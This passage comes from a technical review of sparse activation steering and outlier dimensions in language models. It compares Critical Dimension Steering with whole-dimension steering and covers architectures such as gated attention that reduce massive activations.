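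The curvature study shows that an edit's length can be a poor guide to its effect in a real model. On Llama, the sharp part held 2.6% of the steering vector's squared length, so removing it shortened the edit by only 1.3%. But the removal made the difference between the steered and unsteered next-word probabilities three to four times smaller. Azizi and colleagues attribute essentially all of that difference to the sharp part, because steering with it alone changed the probabilities as much as the full vector did. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because they had scaled the sharp part up to the full vector's length, about six times its natural size.

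Sparse edits may do less harm than full edits at a given strength because masking makes them shorter. But lowering the strength of a full edit also shortens it, so we should compare the methods at strengths that achieve the same intended effect. For example, we could adjust each method until 80% of answers show the wanted behaviour, then compare fluency and accuracy on other tasks. If the sparse edit did less damage, choosing fewer dimensions would have helped in a way that lowering the strength couldn't.

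### Off-target tests of sparse steering

Roh and colleagues come closest to such a comparison in their refusal experiment, which plots success rate against text quality for CDS, whole-dimension steering and random masks. They report that CDS succeeded more often at similar quality, though whole-dimension steering also did well around a quality score of 2.6 out of 5. The experiment used 50 test prompts, so the difference between the peak success rates of 92% and 84% is four prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged both success and quality.

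The table lists what they measured in each experiment.

| Measurement | Exam questions | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target task | Yes | Yes |
| Share of inputs that moved the wrong way | No | No |
| Accuracy on subjects other than the steered one | No | No |
| Text quality | No | Yes |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | No | No |
| Behaviour on harmless requests | No | No |
| Length of the edit | No | No |

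The exam experiment could hardly have revealed a loss of fluency, because the model answers each question with a single letter. By the standards of the work on whole-dimension steering, its largest omission is a measure of reliability. Without a count of how many answers changed in each direction, a net gain of three questions does not rule out that steering made several correct answers wrong.

Studies of other sparse methods measured different outcomes. The language-switching study measured translation quality, which fell somewhat as the number of edited dimensions grew. The AUSteer results described earlier are accuracies on the tasks the method was steering toward.

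The missing measurements for CDS would take little work to collect. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions for each kind of edit. Roh and colleagues already have questions from all 57 MMLU subjects, so they could test the biology edit on the other 56, then do the same with whole-dimension steering at a strength that gives the same gain in biology. If CDS lost fewer points in the other subjects than whole-dimension steering did, that would support their claim that CDS improves one domain without disrupting the rest.

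## Whether large dimensions exist in every model

Every model has a hundred largest dimensions, but in some models they may be barely larger than the rest. Critical Dimension Steering's selection of dimensions would then be almost arbitrary, and we would expect the method to work about as well as a random mask. Comparing models can therefore help show whether the method depends on outliers, and whether a model needs outliers to store knowledge.

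### Massive activations in 18 models

Owen and colleagues looked for massive activations in 18 models. When texts began with the beginning-of-text marker, every model except OLMo-2-7B had them. Without the marker, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B lacked them too. A list of domain-critical dimensions for a Gemma 2 model could therefore change if we left out the marker. For example, dimension 535 of Gemma-2-2b-it is large mainly on the marker.

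Setting the massive activations to zero had very different effects in the 17 models that had them.

| Rise in perplexity on WikiText | Models |
|---|---|
| At least tenfold | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Falcon 7B |
| At most 11% | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4, OPT-6.7B, Falcon 2 11B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 1B and 12B |

Neither model size nor family predicts how much harm zeroing massive activations does. In Gemma 3, perplexity rose by 4% in the 1B model, 25-fold in the 4B model and less than 1% in the 12B model. Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm when massive activations appear abruptly in the first few layers, stay constant, and vanish abruptly near the end, and Gemma 7B is an exception. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found outliers in every model it examined, but they were more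 scattered in OPT-6.7B, which may help explain why zeroing a few of them had no effect in that model.

Roh and colleagues ran their masking test on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2b-it. The base version of Gemma-2-2b-it is in the group of models that zeroing harms most. The same test on Gemma-2-9b-it might show a weaker link between a dimension's size and its importance.

### Does CDS work better where outliers matter more?

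Roh and colleagues steered five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares CDS's lead over whole-dimension steering in each model with the effect of zeroing massive activations in the closest model that Owen and colleagues tested.

| Steered model | Lead of CDS, in points | Closest model tested | Perplexity before and after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 1.58 | Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 → 101.73 |
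| Gemma-2-9b-it | 1.54 | Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 → 7.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 → 18,441 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.93 | OLMo-2-7B | no massive activations |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | none | – |

CDS's lead was about the same in the two Gemma models, although zeroing does far more harm in the smaller one. The lead was largest in OLMo-2-1B, and the 7B OLMo-2 model has no massive activations. So massive activations probably don't explain the lead. It could still depend on less extreme outlier dimensions, or come from CDS's larger choice of settings. Five models are too few to tell, and the 1B OLMo model may differ from the 7B one.

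The language-switching and AUSteer results described earlier come from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All these models use ordinary attention, so the results don't show how sparse steering would work in newer architectures designed to avoid massive activations.

### Training models to have smaller activations

Engineers want smaller activations for practical reasons. Large ones make quantisation harder, and in Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,504, the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) describes an early remedy, which was to modify attention so that its weights couldn't become extremely small or large.

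Owen and colleagues trained Llama-style models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using several remedies. They measured accuracy as the average over seven sets of questions.

| Remedy | Largest activation | Median activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Learned constant in attention | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Target Variance Rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
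| Learned constant and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The learned constant had worked for Sun, Chen and colleagues in GPT-2. Owen and colleagues confirmed that it shrinks GPT-2's massive activations, but it made GPT-2 worse at a commonsense test. In the Llama-style model, it didn't shrink them at all. Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each dimension separately, so one large dimension can no longer shrink the others. Target Variance Rescaling adjusts the weights during training to control how widely they vary. It cut the largest activation sixfold, but the median fell too, so the largest was still over 1,000 times the median and the model still had massive activations by the usual definition.

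Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after each attention head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where Y is the head's output, X is the normalised input to the attention block, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. A head with nothing useful to add can now output almost nothing, without having to put its attention on the first token.

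In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the largest activation per layer from 1,053 to 94 on average, and the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, and MMLU accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. The gate added about 200 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads instead gave an MMLU accuracy of 58.5%. In a smaller model where the gated and ungated versions had the same number of parameters, the gate still helped slightly.

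*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) replaces the Adam optimizer with Muon, prevents the model from amplifying individual dimensions, and keeps extreme values out of tokens' starting vectors, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon alone didn't eliminate outliers, but the three changes together did, and the survey reports no loss of performance. The survey also describes a different method, a penalty on extreme activations, that reduced them from over 10,000 to below 20.

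### Outlier dimensions without massive activations

Removing massive activations doesn't necessarily remove outlier dimensions. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two models without massive activations: Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose learned attention sinks take up unneeded attention weight. Both still had dimensions that were unusually large on nearly every token. In Qwen3-Next, no activation exceeded 38.5, but dimension 1572 was consistently larger than the others. CDS could therefore find clear outliers in such models.

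Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that these dimensions serve mainly to rescale the others through RMSNorm. Their best evidence is the gains, the learned multipliers that RMSNorm applies to each dimension. In one of their models, most gains were close to 1, but the gain for the outlier dimension, 304, was as low as 0.004. The dimension's value was very large, and the gain then shrank it almost to nothing before it entered a block.

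If dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2b-it had a similar gain, steering it would mostly change the block's input from the other dimensions. In the earlier toy example, one dimension is at 115 and the other 2,303 are at 1.17. If the large one has a gain of 0.004, raising it from 115 to 125 increases its input to the block from 0.173 to 0.175, while the input from each of the others falls from 0.44 to 0.41. Roh and colleagues don't report the gains for their domain-critical dimensions, but anyone could read them from the model's public weights.

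If the purpose of outliers is rescaling, a model with another way to rescale should need them less. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, using two other ways to rescale. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm, so a dimension can be large inside the normalisation step without being large in the residual stream. GatedNorm adds a gate after RMSNorm that can shrink each entry.

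| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary attention, activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The gated model whose activations never exceeded 10 did slightly better than the ordinary model, whose activations reached 6,000. Without the gate, capping activations at 100 or less made training fail. Large activations therefore seem to be necessary only when the architecture has no substitute for them. In a larger, 24.6-billion-parameter model, adding GatedNorm to gated attention raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

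The two groups disagree about Dynamic Tanh. Owen and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues found a much higher loss (2.216, compared with 1.964). Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Owen and colleagues used a low rate for all their models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues had to train the Dynamic Tanh model at about a ninth of the ordinary model's rate, because it failed at higher rates. Normalisation may therefore matter partly because it allows faster training.

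### Equal performance doesn't make outliers meaningless

Models with much smaller activations did at least as well on MMLU. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the score on a corrected version of MMLU from 67.5% to 69.7%. A model can evidently store knowledge of biology or law without extreme dimensions. This result counts against Roh and colleagues' hypothesis that such dimensions are a direct consequence of specialisation, at least if they mean that a model cannot specialise without them.

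A dimension can have a meaning in one model even if another model can perform the same tasks without it. For example, rotating Llama 2 removes its outliers, but that wouldn't change whether a dimension tracked a subject in the original model. We therefore have to study Gemma-2-2b-it itself to find out what its dimension 334 represents.

Architectures without massive activations are more useful for testing whether CDS depends on them. We could train two models that differ only in the attention gate, then steer each with both CDS and whole-dimension steering, trying the same number of settings for each method. If CDS did better than whole-dimension steering only in the ungated model, its advantage would probably depend on massive activations. If its advantage were equal in both models, it would not depend on massive activations, though it might still depend on outlier dimensions.

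### Do dimension numbers stay the same?

Within one trained model, the same dimensions tend to be outliers on every text, as Kaul and colleagues showed for GPT-2 Medium. We shouldn't expect different training runs to produce outliers in the same dimensions. Suppose we swap dimensions 334 and 335 everywhere in a model's random starting weights. If nothing else changes, training proceeds as before, except that an outlier that would have formed in dimension 334 forms in 335 instead. Both sets of starting weights were equally likely, so the architecture doesn't make an outlier more likely in one of these dimensions than in the other.

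Dimension 4055 of Llama-3.1-8B behaves much like dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2b-it. From this, Roh and colleagues conclude that models generally have dimensions dedicated to the topic, regardless of the training run. The similarity between two models from different families suggests that the role recurs, but testing whether it depends on the training run would require training the same model several times. Even if the role recurs, someone would have to find the right dimension again in each new model.

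Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the trained weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the largest dimensions of a base model should mostly keep the same indices in its fine-tuned versions. The lower part of a CDS list is less likely to stay the same. On high-school biology questions, the hundredth dimension averages 1.88 and the two-hundredth 1.51, so small changes could move many dimensions in or out of the top hundred. Roh and colleagues steered only fine-tuned models and report no comparison with the base versions, though it would be easy to make.

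### When large dimensions appear during training

Outliers can form early in training. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model without PreAffine or GatedNorm, Qiu, Huang and colleagues saw the largest activations rise rapidly near the start, then decline gradually as the learning rate fell. With PreAffine, these activations surged within the first 10% of training and then shrank quickly, perhaps because the learned multipliers had grown large enough to replace them. With GatedNorm, they did not surge.

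*S2D* reports what looks like the opposite trend, with more severe outliers in more extensively trained models. However, it compared three separate image-text models (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2), which differ in more than the amount of training. Outliers could shrink late in a single run and still be larger in a model with a longer or different training process.

An early rise suggests that dimensions become large because this helps training, before the model has learned much about biology or mathematics. They could still acquire a meaning later. We could check the order by repeating the token analysis on checkpoints from one model's training. If a dimension became large long before it began to favour biology terms, specialisation in biology couldn't have caused its initial growth.
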